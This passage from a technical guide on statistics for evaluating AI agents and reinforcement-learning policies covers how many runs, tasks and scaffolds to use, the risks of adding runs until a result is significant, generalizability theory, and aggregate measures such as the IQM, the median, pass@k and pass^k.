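| 2σ | 37% | 77% | 99% | 5 to 10 |

The recommended sample sizes are less exact than they could be because the simulations skipped many values, including all those between 50 and 100. The corrected formula gives sample sizes of 64, 17 and 6.

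With three runs per agent, an exact two-sided Mann–Whitney test cannot reach significance at the 5% level, however large the difference between the agents. Six scores can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways, and the most extreme result, in which every run of one agent outscores every run of the other, has a p-value of 2/20, or 0.10.

These results are from 2018 and 2019, but evaluators still use them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites the 2018 paper on pilot size and the bootstrap's false positives, and to support using Welch's test. The t-test's assumptions may also suit language-model agents better than trained policies, since a benchmark score that averages hundreds of tasks tends towards a normal distribution. In Bjarnason and colleagues' experiment, a normality test did not reject normality in 11 of the 12 configurations, although with ten runs it would detect only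 strong departures. For trained policies, some researchers argue that results from fewer than 100 seeds are unreliable whichever test is used. The section on confidence intervals covers this dispute.

### Seed counts from two 2026 measurements

In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) measured how uncertainty falls as the number of training runs grows. CRAX is a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, in which a simulated robot must earn rewards while keeping penalties for unsafe actions, such as hitting obstacles, within a limit. Its fast simulator let them train eight algorithms on eight tasks, with 20 runs (seeds) each. For each number of runs, they calculated the half-width of the 95% confidence interval (the "plus or minus" part) as a percentage of the mean score.

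Averaged over tasks and algorithms, the half-width of the confidence interval was about 90% with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. Intervals based on the t-distribution should shrink quickly at first, because their multiplier falls from 12.7 with two runs to 4.3 with three and 2.8 with five. After that, they shrink mostly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of runs, so halving the width takes about four times as many runs.

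Tomilin and colleagues conclude that seeds beyond the fifth add little on most tasks, and they use ten. Whether five are enough depends on the difference to detect. If their confidence intervals are t-based, a half-width of 22% with five seeds implies a standard deviation of about 18% of the mean. Two algorithms would then need to differ by roughly 36% for a comparison to have 80% power with five seeds each, or by about 23% with ten seeds each. With ten seeds, the half-width was around 5% on two tasks and 30% on three others.

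On two tasks, Reacher Reach and Point Push, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to have similar scores and the other 17 varied more. A reader could not have known this from the three-seed interval. This would rarely happen if scores were normally distributed, but some training runs in CRAX fail to learn a useful policy. If 10% of runs fail, there is a 73% chance that a sample of three includes no failures, and the interval then reflects only the variation among successful runs.

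Verma's book *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) applies the power formula to language models trained further with rewards. By his calculation, supporting a claimed gain of 5 percentage points takes 16 seeds for each of the two versions compared, a gain of 3 points takes 44, and a gain of 2 points takes 99. Solving the formula for the standard deviation, σ = δ√(n/15.68), gives close to 5.0 points in all three cases, which is the value Verma reports measuring.

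Verma's σ is about 3.3 times the 1.5 points in the worked example, so each comparison needs about 11 times as many runs. The two figures measure different kinds of variation, because Bjarnason and colleagues repeatedly tested models that were already trained, while each of Verma's seeds is a new training run. A developer who used the 1.5-point figure to compare two training recipes would plan 9 runs to detect a 2-point gain but would need about 99.

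Verma also warns against replacing σ with the variation between successive checkpoints of a single training run, or with the uncertainty that comes from a limited set of test questions. Neither measures how much the final score differs between training runs.

Lowering σ can take fewer resources than adding runs. In one of Verma's comparisons, the model stored in a 4-bit number format had about a third of the standard deviation of the 16-bit version, so it needed about 7 seeds instead of 56. But such a change also alters the system being tested, and Verma had to retract an earlier claim, based on one seed, that the 4-bit version was just as good.

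### Adding runs until the result is significant

Adding runs until a difference becomes significant raises the false-positive rate, even if each test is done correctly. Suppose an evaluator finds no significant difference between two agents after five runs, then adds one run at a time and retests until the p-value falls below 0.05. If the agents are equally good, the gap between their averages still fluctuates as runs accumulate, and each test is another chance for it to cross the threshold. An evaluator who stops at the first significant result never sees the later runs that might have reversed it.

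If normally distributed scores are tested at the 5% level each time an equal number of runs is added, the false-positive rate is about 8% with two tests, 14% with five and 19% with ten. The rate approaches 100% as the number of tests grows without limit.

*Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps* (2026) used simulations to measure the effect of repeated testing on a registry of *skills*, add-ons meant to improve an agent's work. When the registry repeated a t-test after every test variant, it admitted up to 34.5% of useless skills. When it checked a 95% interval after every ten variants, it admitted up to 19.9%. With a t-test at a number of variants fixed in advance, the rate stayed close to 5%, except when the scores without the skill came from an earlier version of the model. The rate was then 65.4%, because the difference in scores included the model's own improvement, and more runs would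 only have made the wrong result look more certain.

Adding runs is legitimate when the plan allows for it. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes a simple way to do this, which is to fix the number of tests in advance and divide the significance level among them. Splitting a 5% level between two tests gives each 2.5%, which raises the z threshold from 1.96 to 2.24 and the maximum number of runs by about 21%. The section on robot policies covers more efficient sequential methods.

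*Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026) shows why evaluators want to add runs. It compares a training method called Simple-PAT with four others by their worst-case results. With five seeds, the differences in one noisy environment were not significant. This was weak evidence that the methods were equal, because a simulation based on those seeds showed that the test had only a 33% chance of detecting a 1.5-fold difference. The chance rose to 69% with ten seeds and 84% with fifteen. With fifteen seeds, Simple-PAT differed from every alternative at p < 0.002. These differences remain significant after correcting for eight tests (two rounds against four alternatives), which lowers the threshold from 0.05 to about 0.006.

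### A decision procedure

1. Decide what the claim is about, since this determines whether to repeat evaluation runs or training runs, and whether to add tasks as well.
2. Choose δ, the smallest difference that would change a decision, before seeing any scores.
3. Estimate σ for the right kind of run, from about 20 runs or by pooling several similar agents. If only a few runs are available, plan with a value well above the estimate.
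4. Calculate 16(σ/δ)² and add one or two runs for the small-sample correction. When comparing several pairs of agents, divide the 5% significance level by the number of comparisons and recalculate.
5. If that is too many runs, calculate the smallest difference the budget can detect. Then either find a way to lower σ or accept that the experiment cannot settle smaller differences.
6. Write down the number of runs, the test and any planned interim tests. Run both agents over the same period on the same version of everything they share, and report the difference with its interval whether or not it is significant.

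## Dividing an evaluation budget among runs, tasks and scaffolds

### When more runs stop helping

The power calculations for evaluation runs apply to a benchmark's own tasks. If those tasks represent a wider range of work, extra runs remove only some of the uncertainty, and the variance formula shows how much.

Take the model DeepSWE-preview under the R2E-Gym scaffold. In the experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues, it solved 34.4% of 500 problems on average, with a standard deviation between runs of 1.5 points. A single attempt at a randomly chosen task has a variance of 0.344 × 0.656 = 0.2257, which splits into two parts:

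- **Attempts.** On fixed tasks, the variance between runs equals the mean of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) divided by 500. Here it is 0.015² = 0.000225, so the mean of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is 0.1125.
- **Tasks.** The remainder, 0.2257 − 0.1125 = 0.1132, is Var(pᵢ), the variation in the agent's chances from task to task.

With N runs, the variance of the score is (0.1132 + 0.1125/N)/500. For one run this is 0.000451, which gives a standard error of 2.12 points and a 95% half-width of 1.96 × 2.12 = 4.2 points. The table repeats the calculation for more runs. Its last column omits the task term, 0.1132, which can be left out when the claim is only about the released tasks.

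| Runs | Similar new tasks | These 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±4.2 points | ±2.9 points |
| 2 | ±3.6 | ±2.1 |
| 5 | ±3.2 | ±1.3 |
| 10 | ±3.1 | ±0.9 |
| Unlimited | ±2.9 | 0 |

Running 500 tasks ten times instead of once takes 5,000 attempts and narrows the interval for similar tasks from 4.2 to 3.1 points. One attempt at each of about 910 tasks would narrow it just as much, and one attempt at each of 5,000 tasks would narrow it to 1.3 points. Even unlimited runs on the 500 tasks would give no more precision than a single run on about 1,000.

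Extra runs reduce uncertainty more when an evaluator compares two agents on the same tasks than when it scores one agent. Tasks that are hard for one agent tend to be hard for the other, so much of the task variation cancels when the evaluator subtracts the scores. Wang notes that this pairing adds the most power when attempts vary more than tasks do. If a second agent has the same variances, and the two agents' chances of success have a correlation of 0.8 across tasks, the half-width for the gap between them is 4.6 points with one run each, 2.3 with ten and 1.9 with unlimited runs. Ten runs halve the uncertainty about the gap but reduce the uncertainty about a single score by only a quarter.

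### Intraclass correlation

The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) is the share of the variance in outcomes that comes from differences between tasks:

ICC = Var(pᵢ) / [ Var(pᵢ) + mean of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) ]

The ICC for DeepSWE-preview is 0.1132/0.2257, or 0.50. If the ICC is 1, each task gives the same result on every run, so a second run adds nothing. At an ICC of 0, the agent has the same chance of success on every task, so repeating a task is as informative as trying a new one. With unlimited runs, the half-width for similar tasks shrinks to √ICC times its one-run value, or 71% of that value when the ICC is 0.5.

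The ICC estimate of 0.50 is rough because it is based on the standard deviation of only ten total scores. The 95% interval for that standard deviation is compatible with any ICC from 0 to about 0.76. An evaluator who has kept the results for each task can use them to estimate the ICC much more precisely.

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, measured the ICC on two benchmarks. GAIA has questions that call for reasoning and tools, at three levels of difficulty, and FRAMES has questions whose answers combine facts from several documents. They used all 165 questions in GAIA's validation set and a random 50 of the 824 in FRAMES, with 64 attempts at each question for most agents. A language model judged the answers, and an attempt that ran longer than 120 seconds counted as wrong. Two agents with web search gave these results:

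| Questions | GPT-4o: accuracy | GPT-4o: ICC | GPT-5: accuracy | GPT-5: ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA Level 1 (53) | 22.7% | 0.56 | 62.3% | 0.77 |
| GAIA Level 2 (86) | 23.2% | 0.66 | 54.2% | 0.75 |
| GAIA Level 3 (26) | 6.6% | 0.30 | 44.2% | 0.63 |
| FRAMES (50) | 63.5% | 0.74 | 77.3% | 0.50 |

The third row shows that repeating attempts does little to narrow the confidence interval when there are few tasks. GPT-5 made 1,664 attempts at Level 3, but the 95% interval for its accuracy still runs from 28% to 60% because there were only 26 questions. If all 1,664 attempts had been independent, the interval would have been 44.2% plus or minus 2.4 points.

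Mustahsan and colleagues also use the ICC to measure an agent's consistency, and conclude that GPT-5 was far more consistent than GPT-4o at Level 3. But their own variances suggest that GPT-4o was more consistent. The variance between attempts at the same question works out at about 0.044 for GPT-4o and 0.094 for GPT-5, so two attempts would disagree about 9% of the time for GPT-4o and 19% for GPT-5. GPT-4o's ICC is low because it failed almost every question almost every time, which leaves little variation between questions. The ICC is a good guide to dividing a budget, but a poor way to compare the consistency of agents with very different accuracy.

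They recommend 8 to 16 attempts per question for structured tasks and at least 32 for complex reasoning, because their ICC estimates stabilized at about those numbers. Much of the change before that point comes from a bias in their formula. They estimate the variation between questions from the variance of the questions' average scores, but with few attempts, chance differences between attempts also affect those averages and inflate the estimate. For GPT-4o at Level 1, this bias alone would turn a final value of 0.56 into 0.64 after two attempts, and they report 0.65. The standard correction divides the variance between attempts by the number of attempts and subtracts the result from the variance of the averages. With that correction, fewer attempts per question may be enough, and the number of questions becomes the main limit on the estimate's precision.

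### Tasks or attempts on a fixed budget

If every attempt costs the same and new tasks are free, the evaluator should use as many tasks as possible and repeat them only when there are no new ones left. Each new task reduces the variance that comes from differences between tasks, while the variance that comes from differences between attempts at the same task depends only on the total number of attempts. In Mustahsan and colleagues' example, 400 attempts spread over 100 tasks give a standard error 68% lower than 400 attempts spread over 10 tasks. They assume an ICC of 0.83, which is higher than any they measured, but at 0.5 the reduction would still be 65%.

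New tasks are rarely free, since somebody has to write them and check the grader. If a new task costs C times as much as an attempt, the number of attempts per task that gives the smallest standard error for the money is:

N = √[ C × (1 − ICC)/ICC ]

With an ICC of 0.5, N is 5 if a task costs as much as 25 attempts, and 1 if a task costs no more than one attempt.

With one attempt per task, an evaluator cannot separate luck from differences between tasks. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) tested a compromise in which every task is attempted once and a random subset is repeated. They used recorded results from LiveCodeBench, with five outputs for each of 880 programming problems, and aimed to estimate the average of all 4,400 results from 1,100 of them. They took one output per problem plus a second for 220 problems, and used the number of pairs whose two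 results disagreed to set the width of the interval around the estimate. Compared with drawing 1,100 results at random, this narrowed the interval in 15 of 16 model configurations, by a median of 30.6%.

On recorded agent episodes, the method's intervals were wider than those from random sampling in 138 of 144 conditions. The method works best when repeated attempts nearly always agree, but DeepSWE-preview's attempts at the same task would disagree about 22% of the time. Covering every problem was still worthwhile in itself, since on LiveCodeBench it cut the squared error of the estimated score by a median of 87%.

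The number of tasks needed also depends on the benchmark. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) replays published results with some of the tasks left out, to find when the smaller test still supports the full benchmark's decisions about which agent is better. When a lead of any size counted, the share of tasks needed was 15% for AppWorld, 25% for tau-bench and 90% for SWE-bench Verified. For SWE-bench Lite, even 95% was too little, mainly because 27% of the comparisons stayed unresolved. When only leads of 10 points counted, 35% was enough. A developer can use these shares to shorten an existing benchmark, but they don't show whether its decisions would hold on new tasks.

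At the other extreme, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran each agent 52 times on a single task. A single task gives no estimate of Var(pᵢ), so the results do not show how the agents would compare on other tasks.

### Models, scaffolds and generalizability theory

If the claim is about a language model rather than a complete agent, scaffolds are a source of variation along with tasks and attempts. Devstral-2's large lead over DeepSWE-preview nearly vanished under a second scaffold, and an evaluator with only one scaffold could not have discovered this by adding tasks. *Generalizability theory*, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, extends the variance formula to such cases. The evaluator estimates a separate variance for each source of variation and each combination of sources, then calculates how reliable a ranking would be with more tasks, attempts or scaffolds.

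In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) applied the theory to 22 benchmarks. Nine came from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which Princeton researchers run, and 13 from the Harbor Index. The HAL data contain 29,923 attempts by 54 models under 13 scaffolds, counting a model tested at two levels of reasoning effort as two models.

Let V stand for a variance, M for the number of tasks and S for the number of scaffolds. If every model attempts the same tasks under the same scaffolds, the reliability of a ranking of models is:

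reliability = V(model) / [ V(model) + V(model × task)/M + V(model × scaffold)/S + V(rest)/(M × S) ]

V(model) measures how much models differ after averaging over all tasks and scaffolds. V(model × task) is large if different models are good at different tasks, and V(model × scaffold) is large if a scaffold helps some models more than others. V(rest) includes chance variation. There is no term for the scaffolds' own variance because a scaffold that helps every model equally doesn't change their ranking. A reliability of 1 means that all the observed variance between models reflects real, lasting differences, and 0.5 means that half of it does.

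As the number of tasks grows without limit, the two terms with M in the denominator vanish and the reliability approaches:

V(model) / [ V(model) + V(model × scaffold)/S ]

If V(model × scaffold) equals V(model), the reliability cannot exceed 0.5 with one scaffold or 0.8 with four, however many tasks the benchmark has.

For a ranking of complete agents, differences due to the scaffold count as real. All the remaining error then shrinks as tasks increase. Hardy and colleagues estimated a reliability of 0.94 to 0.99 for such rankings on the nine HAL benchmarks, against 0.15 to 0.84 for rankings of models. Five of the nine show the pattern:

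| Benchmark | Complete agents | Models | Models, unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online-Mind2Web | 0.97 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| GAIA | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| τ-bench Airline | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.89 |

Of the nine benchmarks, τ-bench Airline would gain the most from unlimited tasks, at 0.097. Adding scaffolds would help more. By the same formula, doubling their number would raise the limit for SWE-bench Verified Mini from 0.55 to about 0.71.

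A benchmark can have a reliability of 0.99 and still fail to separate agents ranked next to each other. The figure describes the whole field, so it can be high when the field includes both very weak and very strong agents, even if the top five are tied. It also applies only to rankings. The reliability of the scores themselves was lower on all nine benchmarks and close to zero on several, because a harder set of tasks or a worse scaffold can lower every score without changing the order.

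### What the reliability estimates assume

The most serious weakness is the small number of scaffolds. The method treats them as a random sample of the scaffolds a developer might use, but each HAL benchmark has only two or three, usually a general-purpose one and one built for that benchmark. Eleven of the 13 scaffolds are each used on only one benchmark. A variance estimated from two or three examples is very uncertain, so the intervals are wide. For example, Hardy and colleagues estimated how closely two scaffolds would agree in their rankings of the same models, and for Online-Mind2Web the estimate was 0.15, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.58. It follows from the algebra that extra tasks cannot remove differences due to scaffolds, but the reliability of any one benchmark is much less certain.

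The HAL data also has only one attempt for most combinations of model, scaffold and task, so V(rest) mixes luck with real differences in how a particular model and scaffold handle a particular task. The study therefore can't show how much a second run would improve a ranking. Measuring that would require several attempts at the same combinations.

The results also depend on which models are compared. If the models are close in ability, V(model) is small and reliability falls, although the same benchmark could rank a more varied group well. The variances are in log-odds, where a rise from 50% to 60% is smaller than a rise from 90% to 95%, so the reliability of published percentages will differ somewhat.

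### Spreading tasks over several benchmarks

When evaluators compare models on agent work in general, the choice of benchmark is another source of variation, because some models do unusually well at customer service and others at programming. Hardy and colleagues added terms for this variation and projected that drawing a fixed number of tasks from nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the reliability of the ranking from about 0.44 to 0.75.

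Breadth can also save money. The full set of HAL tests cost over $47,000. Hardy and colleagues project that about 14 tasks from each benchmark would cost $8,144, or 83% less, and still give a reliability of about 0.71. They also repeatedly drew 15 tasks per benchmark at random. The resulting rankings had an average correlation of 0.93 with the full ranking but put the same model first in only 83% of the draws, so a small, broad test is better for ranking models overall than for identifying the best one.

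They also compared their model estimates with four benchmarks outside the data, using Kendall's τ, which ranges from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones. The average τ was 0.79 for the pooled estimates and 0.46 for a plain average of HAL scores. This is only weak evidence for pooling, because each comparison covered just 6 to 20 models and none of the four improvements was clearly different from zero.

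### Hyperparameters, datasets and seeds

Results for a training method also vary with the data it learns from and with its *hyperparameters*, the settings a developer chooses before training, such as the size of each learning step. Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, compared the effect of hyperparameters with that of seeds and tested how the choice of datasets changes rankings. They studied offline policy learning, in which a program learns from recorded behavior without trying out actions itself. They trained 162,864 policies with ten algorithms on 114 datasets, trying about 200 hyperparameter combinations for most algorithm-dataset pairs.

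Scores varied more between hyperparameter settings than between seeds in 92% of 731 algorithm-dataset pairs, or 83% without outliers. Among the best quarter of settings, scores varied about as much between settings as between seeds. The 92% figure includes many settings that no careful developer would publish, so it mostly reflects poor tuning. Poor tuning can still change which algorithm scores higher. Across 49 datasets, IQL scored below BCQ with the settings from the original papers but above it after tuning.

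Omi and colleagues suggest trying 25 to 50 settings for each algorithm and dataset before running many seeds. They then trained one strong setting from each search with five seeds. This order makes sense because extra seeds don't improve a badly chosen setting, and the best of 50 single-run results is partly due to luck, so it should be confirmed with fresh seeds. But five seeds per algorithm can detect only differences of at least about two standard deviations. Rankings on the continuous-control datasets, which include robot movement, also kept changing after 50 settings, although the best scores had mostly levelled off.

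Developers who can't run such a search can reuse settings that worked on other datasets. Omi and colleagues took the median of the best settings from other datasets and tested it on 25 new environments. They scaled scores so that 0 is random behavior and 1 matches the policy that produced the data. The average of the middle half of scores was 0.47 with a software library's default settings, 0.70 with the median settings and 0.93 with full tuning.

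The choice of datasets also affected which algorithm came first. Omi and colleagues drew thousands of random subsets from their 57 continuous-control datasets and compared each subset's winner with the winner on all 57. The two differed in 25% of subsets of 10 datasets, 15% of subsets of 20, and about 10% of subsets of 25. When the datasets were grouped by whether people, scripts, planners or trained policies had recorded them, the groups' rankings agreed with one another less (an average τ of about 0.17) than rankings from random groups of the same sizes (about 0.26). A benchmark with many datasets from one source can therefore give a stable ranking that does not hold for another source.

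### What to buy more of

Evaluations meant to find serious failures rather than estimate an average score should divide their budget differently. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (2026) argues that repeating every scenario equally wastes money in these evaluations. It instead chooses the scenario for each new attempt based on the harm a failure would cause and the results so far. This finds more of the serious failures, but a plain average of the results would overstate how often the agent fails, because the evaluator repeats the riskiest scenarios more often.

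| Claim | Buy more of | Adds little |
|---|---|---|
| This agent's score on these tasks | Runs over the whole benchmark | New tasks |
| This agent's score on similar tasks | Tasks, with one or a few attempts each | Runs beyond the first few |
| One agent beats another on similar tasks | Tasks that both attempt, then runs | Tasks that only one attempts |
| One model beats another under any scaffold | Scaffolds, the same ones for every model | Tasks under the same scaffold |
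| One model beats another at agent work in general | Benchmarks of different kinds, then scaffolds | Tasks from one benchmark |
| One training method beats another | Hyperparameter settings until both are well tuned, then training runs and varied datasets | Attempts by the same policy |
| This agent has serious failures | Attempts at the scenarios where failure is likely and harmful | Equal repeats of every scenario |

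## Combining runs and tasks into one score

An evaluation of M tasks with N runs produces M × N scores, but a leaderboard usually prints one number per agent. Evaluators can get from the table to the number in several ways, and the choice can decide which agent wins. In an invented example with three tasks and three runs, agent A scores 0.5 every time, and agent B gets these scores:

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Task mean |
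|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Task 2 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Task 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Median of the run | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | |

Averaging over runs first gives B a mean of 0.6 on every task, so its median across tasks is 0.6 and B wins. Taking the median across tasks within each run first gives B 0.3 every time, so the mean of those medians is 0.3 and A wins. A third method pools all nine scores, drops the two lowest and the two highest, and averages the other five. For B, this leaves four scores of 0.3 and one of 1.2, which average 0.48, so A wins narrowly.

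B usually does worse than A but occasionally does much better. Averaging over runs first gives B's good attempts full weight, while the other two methods give them less. A paper that reports only "the median" or "the average" therefore leaves out how it combined runs and tasks, which readers need to know.

### Six ways to summarize the scores

The definitions below mostly follow Agarwal and colleagues. Here xₘₙ is the score on task m in run n, and x̄ₘ is the mean score on task m over runs. The scores are *normalized*, meaning the evaluator has put all tasks on a common scale. On Atari games, 0 usually stands for random play and 1 for an average human.

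The *mean* is the average of the task means, Σ x̄ₘ / M. If every task has the same number of runs, this equals the average of all the individual scores. The mean uses every score but ignores their spread, so one task can dominate it. On the Atari game James Bond, two algorithms reached normalized scores above 50. In a set of 55 games, a score of 50 on one game adds 0.91 to the mean, nearly as much as human-level play (a score of 1) on the other 54 combined.

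The *median of task means* is the middle value of x̄₁ to x̄_M. It does not depend on how far the other task means lie from the middle, so an agent can score zero on nearly half the tasks without changing the median.

The *interquartile mean* (IQM) is the average of the M × N scores left after discarding the lowest and highest quarters. It doesn't depend on how extreme the discarded scores are or which tasks they came from. Conventions differ when the number of scores isn't divisible by four. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) keeps fractions of scores, so with three runs the lowest and highest scores each get a quarter of the middle one's weight. Trimming exactly 2.25 scores from each end would give agent B 0.45 instead of 0.48.

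The *optimality gap* measures how far an agent falls short of a target γ, which is usually 1:

optimality gap = Σ max(0, γ − xₘₙ) / (M × N)

A lower gap is better. The gap doesn't count any part of a score above the target, so a superhuman score on one game cannot make up for a poor one on another.

The *probability of improvement* compares two agents, X and Y. On each task, the evaluator compares every run of X with every run of Y and counts 1 if X scores higher, ½ for a tie and 0 otherwise. If X has N runs and Y has K:

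P(X > Y) = (1/M) Σₘ [ Σᵢ Σⱼ S(xₘᵢ, yₘⱼ) / (N × K) ]

S is 1 if the agent wins a comparison, ½ if it ties and 0 if it loses. This measure ignores the size of the differences, so an agent that is 1% better in every comparison gets the same 100% as one that is twice as good.

A *performance profile* is a curve instead of a number. For each threshold τ, it shows the share of scores above τ:

F(τ) = (number of scores xₘₙ above τ) / (M × N)

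The profile shows the whole distribution of scores and omits only which task and run each score came from. One outlier can move the curve by at most 1/(M × N) at any point. If no score is negative, the area under the curve equals the mean score. An agent whose curve lies above another's everywhere is better at every threshold, but on large benchmarks the curves usually cross.

The table applies these measures to the invented agents.

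| Aggregate | Agent A | Agent B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.50 | 0.60 | B |
| Median of task means | 0.50 | 0.60 | B |
| Mean of per-run medians | 0.50 | 0.30 | A |
| Pooled IQM | 0.50 | 0.48 | A |
| Optimality gap (lower is better) | 0.50 | 0.47 | B |
| Probability of beating the other | 67% | 33% | A |

Their profiles cross at 0.5. All of A's scores and a third of B's are above 0.4, while none of A's and a third of B's are above 0.6.

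### Why the median needs many runs

In the Atari 100k benchmark, an algorithm may learn for only 100,000 steps, or two to three hours of play, on each of 26 games. Researchers who used it commonly reported the median of the 26 task means, because one outlying game can't inflate the median. With few runs, however, this median is biased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the experiment differs from the value that unlimited runs would give.

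For example, suppose an agent's long-run scores on three tasks are 0.4, 0.5 and 2, so the true median is 0.5, and a few runs give each task mean a standard error of 0.2. The third task almost always has the highest mean, so the sample median is the higher of the other two. Picking the higher of two noisy means favors lucky results, so the sample median averages 0.57. With 16 times as many runs, the standard error falls to 0.05 and the average to 0.50. If the third task's score were very low instead, the sample median would tend to be too low.

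Agarwal and colleagues measured the bias by training each algorithm 100 times on every game and drawing smaller sets from those runs. For an algorithm called SPR, the expected median with five runs differed from the median with 100 runs by 0.03, more than a third of SPR's average lead of 0.08 over a competitor. The size and direction of the bias varied between algorithms, so subtracting one algorithm's median from another's does not cancel it.

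The median also varied widely. They concluded that settling comparisons by median takes about 50 to 100 runs on Atari 100k. In one test, they compared SPR with a copy whose scores they had artificially raised. With medians, they needed about 25 runs to establish a 25% increase and 100 runs to establish a 10% increase. The IQM needed fewer runs and was far less biased. For SPR, the expected IQM differed by 0.006 between three runs and 100, while the expected median differed by 0.05.

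### Taking the maximum before averaging

Some papers take the best of several results before averaging. In the invented example, the best of three runs gives B a score of 1.2 on every task and A a score of 0.5. If scores are normally distributed, the best of ten is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, so this method rewards variation as well as ability.

The choice of scoring protocol affected a published comparison between two Atari 100k algorithms, CURL and DER. CURL's developers evaluated each run ten times during training and reported the highest score, whereas the usual protocol scores an algorithm at the end of training. CURL's published median was higher than DER's. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER with CURL's protocol, its results were far above those reported for CURL. Their 100 runs of each algorithm, scored at the end of training, also strongly favored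 DER.

CURL's published result came from 20 runs and DER's from five. More runs could not have fixed the problem, because taking the maximum raises the score of every run.

The reported scores for a third algorithm, SUNRISE, were the maximum over eight hyperparameter settings, taken separately for each game. To measure the effect of this selection alone, Agarwal and colleagues ran DER with eight values of a dummy hyperparameter that changed nothing, and kept the best result for each game. This reproduced a large part of SUNRISE's reported improvement over DER.

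If developers train ten policies and keep the best, the method under test is that whole procedure, which takes ten times as much training as a single run. Its reported score should come from repeating the procedure several times and scoring each selected policy on fresh attempts, rather than from the maximum of one set of runs.

### pass@k and pass^k

For pass-or-fail tasks, two measures make the number of attempts explicit. *pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and *pass^k* is the probability that all k succeed. If attempts at task i succeed independently with probability pᵢ, *pass@k* is 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ and *pass^k* is pᵢᵏ. When k = 1, both equal the ordinary success rate, also called *pass@1*.

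The evaluator doesn't know pᵢ, only that cᵢ of N attempts succeeded. Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a, which is zero if b is larger than a. The standard estimates for one task are:

pass@k = 1 − C(N − cᵢ, k) / C(N, k)

pass^k = C(cᵢ, k) / C(N, k)

The N attempts contain C(N, k) different groups of k. Of these, C(cᵢ, k) contain only successes and C(N − cᵢ, k) contain only failures. With eight successes in ten attempts, 56 of the 252 groups of five contain only successes, so pass^5 is 22%. Every group contains at least one success, so pass@5 is 100%. The benchmark's score is the average of these estimates over tasks.

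Raising the observed success rate to the power k, which here gives 0.8⁵, or 33%, overestimates pass^k. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) explain in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that this happens because the method is equivalent to drawing attempts with replacement, so one success can count several times. If the true chance of success is 50%, the true pass^5 is 3.1%, but this method averages 6.7% with ten attempts.

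The standard estimates are correct on average, but for a single task they can be far off when k is close to N. *AgentWorld* (2026) takes an agent with eight successes in ten attempts, calculates a pass^8 of 2.2%, and interprets this as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. If the agent's true success rate is 80%, that chance is 17%. One more success would have raised the estimate to 20%, and two more to 100%. Averaging over many tasks or choosing a k well below N reduces such jumps.

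Bjarnason and colleagues calculated pass@k and pass^k from their ten runs on SWE-bench Verified. DeepSWE-preview under the R2E-Gym scaffold had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%, so more than half of its first-attempt successes were on tasks it would not solve five times in a row. Devstral-2 under nano-agent was more consistent, with a pass@1 of 63.5%, a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%.

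Here too, the evaluator has to calculate each task's pass@5 and pass^5 before averaging across tasks. Applying the formulas to DeepSWE-preview's overall rate of 34.4% would treat every task as equally hard and give a pass@5 of 88% and a pass^5 of 0.5%. Both are badly wrong because the agent solves some tasks nearly always and others almost never.

For the same reason, two agents with the same mean can differ greatly in pass^k. Suppose one agent succeeds 90% of the time on every task, and another always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and never on the tenth. Both have a mean of 90%. The first has a pass^5 of 0.9⁵, or 59%, and a pass@5 of over 99.9%. The second scores 90% on both. A user who can recognize a failure and try again would prefer the first agent, while one who needs to know in advance which tasks are safe to delegate would prefer the second.

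Current agents score much lower when every attempt must succeed. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, introduced Thinkingbox-Bench, a set of 507 business tasks such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim, and gave each model 20 attempts per task. Claude Opus 5 had a pass@1 of 66.5% and a pass^20 of 47.5%. Kimi-K3 fell from 57.4% to 17.6%, so the gap between the two models grew from 9 points to 30. Qwen3.8-27B solved 89% of the tasks at least once in 20 attempts but only 11% every time. On programming tasks, *SWE Atlas* (2026) reports that scores fall by a factor of two to three from pass@3 to pass^3.

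The choice of k can also determine whether an improvement appears. Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen3.8-27B with a version trained further on rewards from such tasks. The trained version's pass@1 was higher in all five business areas, by 4 to 15 points. At pass@5 the overall difference was no longer significant, and at pass@20 the two versions scored almost the same. The training apparently helped the model succeed more often on tasks it could already solve occasionally, but helped it solve few new ones.

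### Weights and types of mean

Every average also weights its inputs, sometimes in ways the evaluators didn't intend. If an agent succeeds in all ten attempts at an easy task and fails both attempts at a hard one, its success rate is 83% with equal weight per attempt and 50% with equal weight per task. Tasks often have different numbers of attempts when some attempts crash or evaluators repeat interesting tasks.

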